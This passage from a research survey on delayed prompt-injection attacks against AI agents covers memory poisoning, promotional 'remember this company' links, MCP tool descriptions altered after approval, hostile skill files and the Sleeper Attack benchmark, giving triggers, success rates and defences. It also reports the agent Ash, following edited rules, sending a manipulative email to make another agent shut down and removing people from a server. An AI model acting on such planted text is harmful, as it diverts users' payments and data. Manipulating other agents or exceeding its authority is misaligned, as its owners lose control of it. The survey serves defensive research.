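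They also recommend Bedrock's default pre-processing step, in which a model judges whether the user's input is safe. This seems less likely to help, since the user's input was an ordinary request with a link in it. Their advice to limit which websites the agent can open looks stronger. The agent used the same tool to read the hostile page and to contact the attacker's server, so a list of approved sites would have blocked the attack at both points. With such a list, though, the assistant could no longer read whatever link a user finds. Lu and Chen also advise developers to filter outside content and keep logs of prompts and memory activity. Palo Alto Networks sells several of the products the post recommends.

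### When the text is already in memory

Amazon's answer relies on catching hostile text before the agent saves it. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens if that fails. The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, studied agents that handle cryptocurrency, where nobody can reverse a mistaken payment. They worked with ElizaOS, an open-source framework whose bots together managed more than $25 million.

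ElizaOS kept a single history for all of an agent's users and all the services it was connected to. In one experiment, an attacker sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat service. The agent answered only the harmless question at the end but stored the whole message. When someone later asked the agent on X to transfer money, it sent the money to the attacker's address. The experiment ran on a test network, so no real money moved. One message could redirect the payments of everyone who used the agent, whereas the page in Unit 42's set-up could harm only the user who supplied the link.

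To measure the problem, the researchers built a benchmark called CrAIBench. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order, and 564 attacks on them. Each attack came in two versions with the same core text. One appeared in a tool's output, as in ordinary indirect prompt injection, and the other in a record of past actions that the software supplied as memory. The researchers gave the ordinary version extra persuasive wording that had worked best in an earlier benchmark but introduced the memory version with only a neutral phrase, so the comparison favoured ordinary injection.

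They tested four models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The defences were markers that labelled retrieved content as data, a system prompt warning against harmful instructions from tools or memory, and one requiring the user's confirmation before any financial transaction. On the strongest model, ordinary injection almost never succeeded, but attacks through corrupted memory succeeded 55.1% of the time.

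Patlan and colleagues think this is because the planted text blends into a history that the model treats as its own. The markers and warnings help a model notice a suspicious command in a web page, but a record of past behaviour looks like evidence of what the user wants. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas's summary for Princeton's AI Lab, describes a more practical weakness in the confirmation rule. The agent asked for permission but had already filled in the attacker's address, so a user who did not check it would still have paid the attacker.

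The 55.1% rate covers only the last step of an attack, because the researchers put the corrupted text directly into the retrieved memory. A real attacker would first have to get the text saved and retrieved, so the overall rate would be lower. The models tested are also old now. The gap between the two kinds of attack is more informative than either rate, and Li and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models.

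Additional training worked much better than warnings. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 blockchain requests with corrupted-memory variants and 3,000 harmless tasks. On single-step tasks, 103 of 121 memory attacks (85.1%) succeeded before the training and two (1.7%) succeeded afterwards. Prompt-based defences stopped only about 30%. The trained model also completed slightly more tasks when it wasn't under attack. But the researchers did not test it on longer tasks, and attackers who knew about the training could try attacks that look less like the training examples.

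Patlan and colleagues favour training over fixed rules, such as a list of approved payment addresses, because rules remove much of the autonomy people want from these agents. In *Guarding AI memory* (2026), Microsoft relies more on rules, at least for deciding who can access which memories, and argues that ordinary software should enforce them because instructions to a model are not a reliable barrier. This seems right for the Discord attack. If ElizaOS had kept each user's history separate, the attacker's message could not have affected another user's transfer, however the model might have interpreted it.

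### "Summarize with AI"

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports attempts to influence the memory of real people's assistants. Over 60 days, researchers who work on Microsoft's Defender security products reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found 50 distinct promotional prompts meant to do this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and food.

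The companies mostly used buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Such a button opens the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. In the most aggressive examples, companies tried to save whole passages of marketing copy in the assistant's memory.

Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that make it as easy as installing a website plugin. Their makers advertise them as a form of search-engine optimisation, which means getting a site to appear higher in search results. De Wet (2026) reports in *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild* that the engineer behind one of these tools, CiteMET, said the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive. The intention may well have been innocent, but a reader who clicks for a summary has not agreed to change what the assistant will recommend later.

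These links also expose a gap in Rehberger's proposed rule that an assistant should save a memory by itself only when the user's message clearly asks for it. The link fills the user's input box with a message that clearly asks for this, so the message satisfies the rule. The text is labeled as the user's, which is technically correct but misleading because the company wrote it. An assistant could close the gap by treating any message filled in by a link as outside text until the user has read and approved it.

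All the companies were real businesses, including one security vendor, and Microsoft emphasises that none were hackers or scammers. This is partly because the researchers counted only links with a promotional purpose, which a criminal's link would not normally have. The number of companies is probably too low, because the researchers would have missed any button whose link nobody sent by email.

Microsoft could not establish how much effect the prompts had. It showed one assistant saving an invented website as a trusted source, so the method can work. But it says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported. It gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the text, or how many later answers changed.

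The serious harms in the post are invented examples: a company signs an expensive contract with the wrong supplier, a small business loses its reserves in cryptocurrency, and a parent gets bad advice about a child's game. Right after the first example, Microsoft writes, "This isn't a thought experiment," which is true of the attempts to plant recommendations but not of the contract.

### Why this is a weak form of delayed instruction

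A saved request to recommend a company is a delayed instruction, because it tells the assistant to act later. Any later question on the subject meets its condition, so the attacker doesn't have to predict a particular reply or date. Someone who reads about accounting software today may well ask about it again. The action is mild, since the assistant only becomes somewhat more likely to name one company and doesn't open a file or send anything out. Some of the prompts are closer to planted facts, because they describe the company as authoritative and leave the assistant to draw the conclusion.

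This makes success hard to define. Li and colleagues' indicator U, which is either 1 or 0, works well for a stolen document or a redirected payment. A recommendation is different because the assistant might have made it anyway. The effect is the difference between two probabilities:

P(recommends the company, with the saved text) − P(recommends the company, without it)

Suppose an assistant names a company in 30% of its answers about accounting software without the saved text and in 45% with it. One in three of the recommendations made with the saved text would then be due to it, but a tester could not tell which ones from any single conversation. The tester would have to ask the same questions many times with and without the saved text, and Microsoft published no such comparison.

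The expected harm to an individual user is usually small, but it could add up across many users. It matters more for health and money, which several of the prompts concerned. Microsoft also points out that some of the sites carry comments and forum posts. An assistant that has learned to trust such a site may also trust what strangers write there.

### How much malicious use is on record

Warnings about memory attacks became more common during 2026. In April, a Cisco researcher argued in an interview in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that organisations should govern AI memory as strictly as passwords and identities. The warning that drew the most press attention that summer came from the security company Forcepoint, in Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*. It describes a travel assistant that reads hidden text on a web page and saves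 a fake booking service as the official one. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the fake service.

Faizan calls the accompanying example "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". It is a short program, with no language model, that searches a page for certain phrases, saves the text that follows them, and repeats it when someone asks about travel. The program illustrates the idea clearly, but it gives no evidence that a real assistant would save the text, because the code does so automatically.

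Faizan proposes giving each new memory a risk score before the agent saves it. The score rises if the text is written to shape future behaviour, introduces an unfamiliar contact or contradicts an existing memory, and the agent holds risky entries until the user confirms them. This would probably catch many of the promotional prompts Microsoft found, since all of them contained an open request to remember something. It would be less useful against a false detail phrased as an ordinary fact that mentions no new contact.

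Press coverage made the threat sound more immediate. The headline of IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* calls memory poisoning "a huge security risk", but the article describes a proof of concept and reports no victims. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* adds that the technique has worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. It names no malicious case and cautions that laboratory success rates may be optimistic and that realistic deployments remain understudied. In November, O'Flaherty (2026) quoted David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* Kasabji described no incident, but explained how an attacker could plant a fact that an assistant may act on weeks later.

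The best-documented use outside the laboratory is still the promotion Microsoft reported in February. There appears to be no public case of a criminal planting text in an assistant's memory and later using it to steal money or data. In its June post on guarding memory, Microsoft warns that "attackers are already thinking across turns", but it labels the attack it describes as hypothetical and draws on reports from researchers, including Rehberger.

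The lack of known cases is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for an older kind of attack. A victim would see an ordinary answer or a completed booking, and the page that caused the harm might have disappeared weeks earlier. Microsoft says these attacks are harder to investigate because the harm occurs away from the original context.

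## Files, scheduled runs and tool descriptions that change after approval

In the attacks on memory, the hostile text existed from the start, and the agent read it before any harm occurred. An outsider can also offer something harmless, wait until a user or an agent trusts it, and then change it. A reviewer who checks it before approval will find nothing wrong. The long wait then usually comes between approval and the agent's first reading of the hostile text.

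### Rules in a document that an outsider could edit

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in early 2026 when twenty AI researchers tried to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had memory, email, a command line and Discord accounts. One researcher, who did not own the agent Ash, persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the researcher could keep editing it.

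The researcher then added "holidays", days on which agents were supposed to behave a particular way. One told Ash to try to get other agents to shut down. Another allowed agents to send professional emails without permission, and a third only changed how Ash talked to different users. When someone reminded Ash of the holiday and pointed it to the constitution, Ash followed the rules and sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email meant to make it shut down.

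The researcher also added a list of banned members, with alleged reasons. When asked to enforce the list, Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. Ash also sent the link to other agents without being told to, which could have spread the rules further.

The rules named special days, but a person's reminder triggered Ash's behaviour, not the date. OpenClaw can start an agent on a schedule, so Ash might have noticed a holiday by itself. But scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, and an upgrade on 10 February fixed only part of the problem. The study therefore can't show whether the date alone would have triggered the behaviour on a system with reliable scheduling.

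Ash's memory file contained only a link, so an owner who inspected the file every day would have seen no change when the linked content was edited. Shapira and colleagues think that holidays aroused less suspicion than plain rules would have, though they did not compare the two. An agent in the same study refused cruder attempts, such as instructions in an image and fake configuration commands.

The paper demonstrates this on one agent, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5, and reports neither a success rate nor a fix. The simplest fix would be to stop an agent from taking its rules from any document that people other than its owner can edit.

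### What an agent reads when it wakes on a schedule

OpenClaw's scheduled check is called a heartbeat. By default, the software starts the agent every 30 minutes with an instruction to work through a checklist stored in a file. The agent may check email, read a news feed or look at a social network. The user sees nothing unless the agent finds something that needs attention.

These checks share a session with the user's conversation, so what the agent reads overnight can still be in its context when the user asks a question in the morning. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, tested whether false claims could reach the user this way. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and used five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

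The posts contained planted facts and no instructions. Some recommended a software version with a known security flaw, some promoted the riskier of two invented financial services, and some cited academic papers that do not exist. Each agent then answered a related question in the same session. When the post appeared to come from a moderator and every comment agreed with it, the boldest agent gave a misleading answer 61% of the time and the sceptical one 17%. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's authority, and an attacker can fake that agreement by opening several accounts. Letting the agents search the web did not reliably help.

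To see whether the claims lasted, the researchers varied whether and how a user asked the agent to save what it had learned, then asked the question in a new session. The agents stored none of the false claims without a request, 27% after a casual hint, and 91% after an explicit request to review the session and update the memory file. They then gave misleading answers in 18% of runs after the hint and 76% after the explicit request. If they could search the web, those rates were 11% and 42%.

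If every misleading answer came from a stored claim, about five in six of the claims stored after the explicit request affected a later answer (0.756 / 0.911 ≈ 0.83). The percentages are consistent with 45 runs for each kind of request, so they are fairly rough. In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed the false post with harmless ones and let OpenClaw trim its context as usual, and some false claims still reached later sessions.

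The scheduled run brought the claim into the agent's context, and the user's later question triggered the harm. If a scheduled run led the agent to carry out a planted instruction with no user present, the run itself would be the trigger. The heartbeat checklist is a plausible place for such an instruction, because OpenClaw agents can edit their own files, but neither study tested this.

Zhang and colleagues used the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. A fix proposed on 16 February would have removed scheduled checks with nothing to report from the session's transcript. The researchers argue that this would leave the main weakness, the shared session, in place. Running the checks in a separate session would be a stronger fix, and OpenClaw can already do this for another kind of scheduled task. But a check that cannot see the conversation is worse at judging what the user would want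 to know.

### Tools that change after a user approves them

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server, the program that offers the tools, supplies a written description of each one. The agent's software puts these descriptions in the model's context to tell the model which tools it can call. A model can therefore follow an instruction in a tool's description without using the tool.

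Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) warned on 1 April that a server could change its tool descriptions after the user had approved them, a change it called a "rug pull". Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated one in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted WhatsApp server and to their own server, which offered a fact of the day. Their tool's description was harmless at the first launch, but from the second launch it contained instructions about WhatsApp. When the agent next sent a message, it added the user's chat history and sent the message to a number the researchers had chosen, without ever calling the fact-of-the-day tool.

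The restart later changed the description, and the request to send a message then triggered the agent. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but part of the text was out of view and the recipient appeared only as a phone number. The software did not notify users that a description had changed. Invariant Labs adds that a server could change the description for a short period or for selected users, but did not demonstrate this. The post reports no changes by Cursor or other software makers.

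The researchers also tried sending similar instructions in an ordinary WhatsApp message, which worked but took more effort. They suggest that models may give more weight to a tool's description than to its output. If so, an attacker who can change a description has an advantage over one who can only send the user a message.

In August 2026, someone tried to spread a server of this kind in public. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for the company Pillar Security, describes the server, which offered to format and summarise text. After a user's software had made three tool calls, the server returned new tool descriptions that told the agent to look for login credentials and hide the search from the user. A short test would probably end before the third call. Fogel confirmed the switch by sending the server harmless text.

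One GitHub account proposed changes connected with this server to 23 unrelated software projects in 74 minutes. When Fogel reviewed the proposals, the projects had closed 19 without merging them, and four were still open. The report names no victim, so this is good evidence of a real attempt at theft but not of a successful one.

Earlier, in September 2025, the email service Postmark warned users about a fake MCP package circulating under its name. The first 15 versions were harmless, but version 1.0.16 secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* cites the security company Koi Security's figure of 1,500 weekly downloads, which can include repeat installations.

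Koi Security writes that the tool had become part of developers' daily work before the change. That seems overstated, because the tool was harmless for about two days at most. Another security company, Snyk, dates the first version to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September. By 25 September the package was no longer available.

In this case, the agent sent each email as the user asked, and the tool's code added the extra recipient. A model trained to resist prompt injection would have been no safer, because there was no delayed instruction for it to recognise.

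Cursor itself had a similar weakness in how it handled files. It kept its MCP settings, including the command that starts each server, in a file inside the project folder, so anyone with permission to edit a shared project could change them. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor asked the user to approve each server's entry once and then remembered only the entry's name. After a user had approved a harmless entry, the researchers replaced its command. Cursor ran the new command every time the user opened the project, without asking again.

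In this case too, ordinary software carried out the harmful step. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists Cursor versions 1.2.4 and earlier as affected. Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The researchers tested the fix and confirmed that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request.

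### Skill files

A skill can also change after a user installs it. At the start of a session, the agent usually sees only the skill's name and a short description, so an instruction in the full text can go unread for months, until the user asks for something the skill covers, such as a slide presentation.

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents follow hostile instructions in skills. Its benchmark has 202 combinations of an instruction and a user's task, across 23 skills. Of these, 76 use plainly harmful instructions, such as to delete the user's files. The other 126 use instructions, such as to upload every document to a backup server, that might be legitimate depending on an organisation's rules.

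The benchmark shows what could happen once a hostile change reaches the agent, but it does not test a change after approval, because the hostile instruction was in the skill from the beginning. On the plainly harmful instructions, attack success rates in single runs ranged from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 15.9% and GPT-5.2 at 18.3%. Rates rose for most models when the researchers tried several positions in the file, so a single trial can make a model look safer than it is. AI companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

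The rates for the ambiguous instructions are less certain. With no security policy, the paper's text gives 41% to 79%, but its detailed table gives 8.6% to 67.6%. In both, Haiku 4.5 followed the fewest and Gemini 3 Flash the most. In the table, Haiku also completed the fewest of the users' own tasks, so some of its apparent resistance may come from following skills less well in general.

Haiku 4.5 is also the model that accepted false claims from social posts in the heartbeat experiments. The two studies used different tasks, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, they show that a model can refuse most hostile commands and yet be easily misled by planted false claims.

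Schmotz and colleagues asked seven models to check skills before installation and say whether they would recommend them. The models recommended 88% to 99% of the clean skills, but only 4% to 35% of those containing a hostile instruction. They often wrongly rejected skills when a policy expressly allowed the instructed action, and two Claude models rejected every such skill. This kind of check could also catch many hostile changes, but only if the software repeats it whenever a skill changes.

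### What asking again can catch

A single approval fails when software records approvals by name and the contents behind the name can change. Suppose a user approves a tool, and some days later the server supplies a different description for it. If the software checks only the name, it treats the new description as approved, whatever it contains.

A better check uses a hash, a short code computed from a text that in practice changes whenever the text does. When the user gives approval, the software stores the hash H(d(0)). Before it passes a description to the model, it checks whether

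H(d(t)) = H(d(0))

If a tool's description has changed since the user approved it, the software can hold back the new description, show the user what changed and ask for approval again. Invariant Labs recommended checking descriptions this way, and Fogel gives similar advice. This check would have caught the changed descriptions in both the WhatsApp demonstration and Deadbugz.

Pinning a version means continuing to run the exact release the user approved. Pinning an early version of the fake Postmark package would have protected its users. Pinning would not have stopped Deadbugz or the WhatsApp demonstration, because the code that made the switch was there from the start. Most of the Deadbugz proposals also pointed to a remote server whose operator decides what code it runs, so users had no version to pin. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone approves the new release.

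A hash can reveal changes only in the text it is computed from. A hash of the fake Postmark tool's description could have stayed the same while the code began copying emails. A hash of Ash's memory file would not have changed when the new holidays appeared, because they were in a linked document and the link stayed the same. The software would have had to check the linked document as well.

Harmful changes are even harder to detect in a tool's output than in its description. People use a weather service because its answers change, so a new answer isn't suspicious in itself. An approved tool can one day return a hostile instruction without any change to its name, version or description.

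Asking for approval again also depends on people reading what they approve. Cursor's rule is strict enough that some prompts will be for trivial edits, such as an extra space, and users who see many of these may stop reading closely. Showing only the changed lines would help, unless important text is out of view, as it was in the WhatsApp demonstration.

The most useful advice may be Fogel's recommendation to put sensitive actions, such as reading credentials, running code or sending email, under fixed rules that a tool's description cannot override. These rules can limit the damage even when nobody notices a change. Schmotz and colleagues also recommend giving each skill only the permissions it needs.

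### The evidence for each trigger

Financial agents seem especially exposed to triggers in their environment, because they may act on prices, deadlines and data from outside services. *The Hidden Threat of Dormant Injections in Long-Term LLM Agents*, an undated Fraunhofer IIS post by Ching-Yu Kao of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, reports preliminary experiments with such agents. Planted instructions stayed in an agent's memory or history for "extended periods" and reliably influenced its decisions once a condition was met. Common defences often failed to detect them until the agent had taken a risky action, and in many cases nobody could reliably trace the source.

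The post omits the success rates, the number of runs, the length of the delay, and the names of the models and defences, so "reliably" could mean nine runs out of ten or 900 out of 1,000. Kao also does not say what the conditions were, so the experiments are not evidence for any particular trigger in the table below.

| Trigger | Best public evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Date | None found for a date alone | In a live demonstration, Ash followed rules for special days, but only after a person's reminder |
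| Scheduled run | None found for a planted instruction; laboratory result for planted facts | Agents picked up false claims during scheduled checks, and a user's later question triggered the harm |
| File change | Live demonstration | Cursor ran a replacement command from a file the user had already approved |
| Tool or API response | Incident, with no confirmed victim | The Deadbugz server sent hostile descriptions after three ordinary tool calls |

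## The Sleeper Attack benchmark: seven models and three kinds of stored state

The demonstrations on Gemini, Bedrock and Cursor each show a delayed attack working on one product. They can't show whether a delay makes an attack more likely to succeed, or which kind of stored state is weakest, because each used a different agent and goal. Li and colleagues, who formally described the Sleeper Attack, also built a benchmark that allows these comparisons. They published it in May 2026 and later revised it.

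### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 474 cases, each in four versions, which makes 1,896 tests. One version is an ordinary prompt injection. In the other three, the hostile text stays in the session history, memory or a skill until a harmless later request triggers it. In the main tests, the trigger is the next request.

The attacker's goals include unauthorised payments, account takeovers and leaks of personal or financial data. The researchers use three strategies to reach these goals: planted instructions, planted facts and eliciting instructions. Eliciting instructions have the agent first ask the user for details the attacker doesn't know, such as an account number.

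The agents work in a simulated environment with 330 tools, based on ToolEmu. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the result of every tool call, so no real emails are sent and no real money moves. It also plays the user when an agent asks a question.

Li and colleagues found language models too unreliable to judge whether an attack had succeeded, so they gave each case its own fixed rules, which a program checks. An attack counts as successful only if the agent makes all the required tool calls in the right order, with the attacker's values in the critical fields.

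Language models drafted and reviewed the rules, and two people audited 100 of them. The two gave the same verdict on 97, and both marked nine rules as incorrect. If the sample is typical, about one rule in ten is wrong, which is too few to explain the largest gaps in the results but enough to make small differences between models doubtful.

The rules may also miss some harm. When an instruction planted in memory was meant to leak private data, agents completed an outbound action, such as sending an email, in 50.9% of runs, but only 28.8% met every rule. Some of the other outbound actions may have been partial leaks.

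### Planted facts succeed most often

The researchers ran every test on seven models. The table shows the average attack success rates.

| Strategy | Within one request | Session | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Eliciting instruction | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Planted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Every delayed version of the attack succeeded more often than the immediate one. Planted facts worked best in all three kinds of state, probably because the agent never has to accept a suspicious command.

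Across all four versions, agents still completed the user's task in 77.9% of runs with planted instructions, so a user who looked only at the result would often see nothing wrong. With planted facts, agents completed the task in 29.1% of runs, mainly because using the false detail means getting the task wrong.

### Why the rankings reverse

A model's resistance to immediate attacks says little about how it handles delayed ones. These are the results for planted instructions:

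| Model | Within one request | Session | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24.1% | 37.7% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9% | 74.1% | 21.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 6.2% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.7% | 13.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.1% | 13.0% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.1% | 42.0% | 25.3% | 0.0% |

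Gemini-3.1-Pro looks fairly safe in the first column, but instructions planted in skills succeeded against it 15 times as often. GPT-5.4 acted on none of the instructions left in the session and about a third of those left in memory or skills.

The order changes because the kinds of state test different abilities. Text in the session history stays in the model's context, so the attack depends only on whether the model still follows it. An attack through memory or skills also requires the model to save the text with a tool and read it again later. Agents in the benchmark are instructed to review all their memory at each new request and to read the relevant skills before they use a tool, so a model that always follows these instructions will read the planted text every time. Li and colleagues suggest that some models also treat a skill as authoritative once they have read it, which would fit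 Gemini-3.1-Pro's result.

A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is bad at using its stored state. The researchers tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. False facts planted in skills succeeded against the smallest model in 1.3% of runs and against the largest in 53.7%. When the facts were planted in the session, where the model has nothing to save or look up, the rate fell from 88.0% for the smallest model to 75.3% for the largest. The largest model was somewhat better at resisting the false fact, but it was so much better at using skills that the attack through them succeeded more often. Dash and colleagues likewise conclude that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more freely are easier to poison.

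The attack strategy can also change a model's ranking. In attacks through the session, eliciting instructions never worked on Qwen3.5-Flash, but planted facts misled it in 80.0% of runs.

### Text that is saved but has no effect yet

In 2,314 of 6,636 runs (35%) of the memory and skill tests, the agent updated its stored state but the attack did not succeed in that session. Agents saved planted instructions in 83% of the runs that contained them and later carried out about 43% of those instructions. They saved planted facts less often, in 68% of runs, but the attack then succeeded 73% of the time.

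Li and colleagues tested whether failed attacks were still dangerous by taking runs in which Qwen3.5-Plus had saved the text but the attack had failed, and triggering them again in a new session. For planted instructions in memory, the success rate among saved cases rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. The rate rose from about 35% to 73% when runs where the model saved nothing are included.

A second attempt explains only part of this. The attack had failed in 59.0% of the saved cases, and about three quarters of those succeeded in the new session (44.6 / 59.0 ≈ 0.76), well above the rate on the first attempt. This is possibly because the old session still contained the tool result with the instruction to save the note, while in the new session the agent saw only the note. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

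For planted facts in memory, the rate rose from 60.7% to 94.3%. Rates for skills hardly changed, with the rate for planted instructions going from 27.2% to 28.6%. Qwen3.5-Flash was less vulnerable, but its rate for planted instructions in memory still rose from 8.5% to 18.3%.

### Longer delays

The researchers also put up to 20 requests between planting and trigger, using only planted facts and Qwen3.5-Plus.

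| Kind of state | After 1 request | After 5 | After 12 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 62.7% | 46.7% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Memory | 49.3% | 48.0% | 39.7% | 42.7% |
| Skills | 68.5% | 62.1% | 62.2% | 63.1% |

The session rate fell by 22 percentage points, mostly within the first few requests. This makes sense because the false fact becomes a smaller part of a growing conversation, whereas a saved note stays the same. Each figure comes from about 150 runs, so the smaller declines for memory and skills could be due to chance.

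### Different kinds of trigger

In the main session tests, the condition for a planted instruction is based on which tool the agent calls for the later request. An appendix reports tests in which the researchers reworded that request to include other cues, with 50 cases for each kind of cue.

| Cue in the later request | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call only | 12% | 12% |
| A time | 88% | 82% |
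| An emotion | 86% | 76% |
| A place or keyword | 72% | 64% |
| Two cues combined | 78% | 72% |

These differences are large, given that the rewording leaves the user's task the same. Testing only one kind of trigger would have made both models look much safer than they are. But none of the rewordings added a detail unrelated to any trigger, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the cue and how much from the longer request.

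The time cue is a time that the user mentions, so the result doesn't show that a date alone can trigger an attack.

### Defences

Li and colleagues tried three defences that require no retraining of the agent's model. The simplest gives the agent written rules to put the current request first, treat stored text as supporting material, and save only what the user clearly wants to keep. The second uses a separate model to review each tool result and attach a warning to anything that looks unsafe. The third also checks every proposed change to memory or skills and blocks those it judges unsafe.

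At best, the defences roughly halved the average attack success rate, from 31.8% to 16.4%. About one attack in six still worked.

The paper's first version reports that warnings reduced the success rate of planted facts in memory from 49.3% to 28.7% on Qwen3.5-Plus. But planted instructions in memory succeeded slightly more often with either defence, rising from 35.2% with neither to 42.0% with the rules and 38.9% with the warnings. These increases are small enough to be due to chance.

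Blocking a write has an advantage over warning the model because it keeps the text out of later sessions. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three defences that give the model extra text. They found that these defences mainly made agents less likely to save hostile instructions, and rarely stopped agents from acting on instructions they had already saved. In one test, the researchers told agents that they could inspect and edit their stored files and challenge suspicious entries, but no agent changed or deleted anything during the later sessions.

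### Obliging tools and a cooperative user

The simulated tools make attacks easier in some ways, because the model that writes their results has instructions never to refuse a call and to report success where it can. A real bank might demand a second login or hold an unusual payment, and a real company might require a manager's approval.

To check whether the results depended on the simulation, Li and colleagues ran 150 tasks on each of two models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The agent actually fetched web pages, edited files, queried a database and contacted local web services, though the researchers stored search results so that both models saw the same ones. About 40% of the attacks succeeded. The average over all the delayed tests in the simulation was also about 40%, but the models and tasks differed, so the match may be a coincidence. The check shows that delayed attacks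 can work with real tools, but not how often they would get past the controls of a bank or an email provider.

The simulated user affects only the eliciting instructions. It is instructed to be generally cooperative and supplies any relevant detail the agent asks for unless it explicitly refuses. Agents obtained every detail they needed in 50.9% of the delayed runs, and the attack succeeded in 62.4% of those runs. Real users might refuse, misunderstand the question or not know the answer.

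*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people and found the simulated users "excessively cooperative". The success rates for eliciting instructions are therefore probably too high. This problem doesn't affect the results for the other two strategies, because they don't need the user to reveal anything.

### Does a delay really help the attacker?

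Xu and colleagues found the opposite order with their benchmark, CarryoverBench. Immediate attacks succeeded more often than attacks through memory on all five models they tested, even though a memory attack counted as a success if it worked in any of five later sessions. The benchmark has 101 attacks on Nanobot, an open-source personal assistant, with harmless stand-ins for its tools. Li and colleagues also tested two of the five models.

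| Model | Benchmark | Immediate | Through memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Sleeper Attack | 3.7% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | CarryoverBench | 22.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Sleeper Attack | 6.2% | 25.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | CarryoverBench | 60.0% | 38.9% |

CarryoverBench has only 35 immediate attacks and 36 attacks through memory, so its rates are imprecise. Its immediate attacks still succeeded far more often than those in the Sleeper Attack benchmark, and differences in the hostile text may be the main reason. Li and colleagues adapted their immediate text from a benchmark published in 2024, and developers may have trained newer models to resist that style. For the delayed attacks, they refined a template for each strategy and kind of state on a separate model, then used it unchanged in every test.

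A third benchmark, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It put hostile text in one tool result and followed the agent through later tasks with five different memory systems. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model than any in the Sleeper Attack study. When the text was not adapted to the memory system, the agent was more likely to misbehave during the task in which it read the text than during a later one. Adapting the text made misbehavior more likely in the later task instead. Both results held for all five systems. With one of them, Letta, adapting the text raised the share of later tasks affected from 15.3% to 46.3%.

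Whether delayed attacks look stronger than immediate ones therefore depends partly on which kind of attack the researchers wrote their text for. The Sleeper Attack results are good evidence that a model can pass an immediate test and fail a delayed one, but weaker evidence that delay itself makes an attack more effective. The success rates for delayed attacks are also not an upper limit, because the templates were fixed and an attacker who tailors the text may do better.

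CarryoverBench also covers a trigger that the Sleeper Attack benchmark and the OpenClaw studies left out. Thirty of its attacks are meant to make the agent save a planted instruction in its checklist for scheduled runs, which start with no user present. GPT-5.4 saved the instruction in only 3.3% of these tests and Qwen3-235B-A22B in 93.3%. On every model, at least 89% of the saved instructions led to the harmful action in one or more later runs, which is unsurprising because the software prompts the agent to carry out whatever the checklist contains. These results are laboratory evidence that a scheduled run can trigger a planted instruction by itself.

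### How full the memory is

An agent in the Sleeper Attack benchmark reviews its whole memory at each request, so it always reads a planted note. An assistant that someone has used for a year may have hundreds of notes and retrieve only a few of them, so it could miss the planted one.

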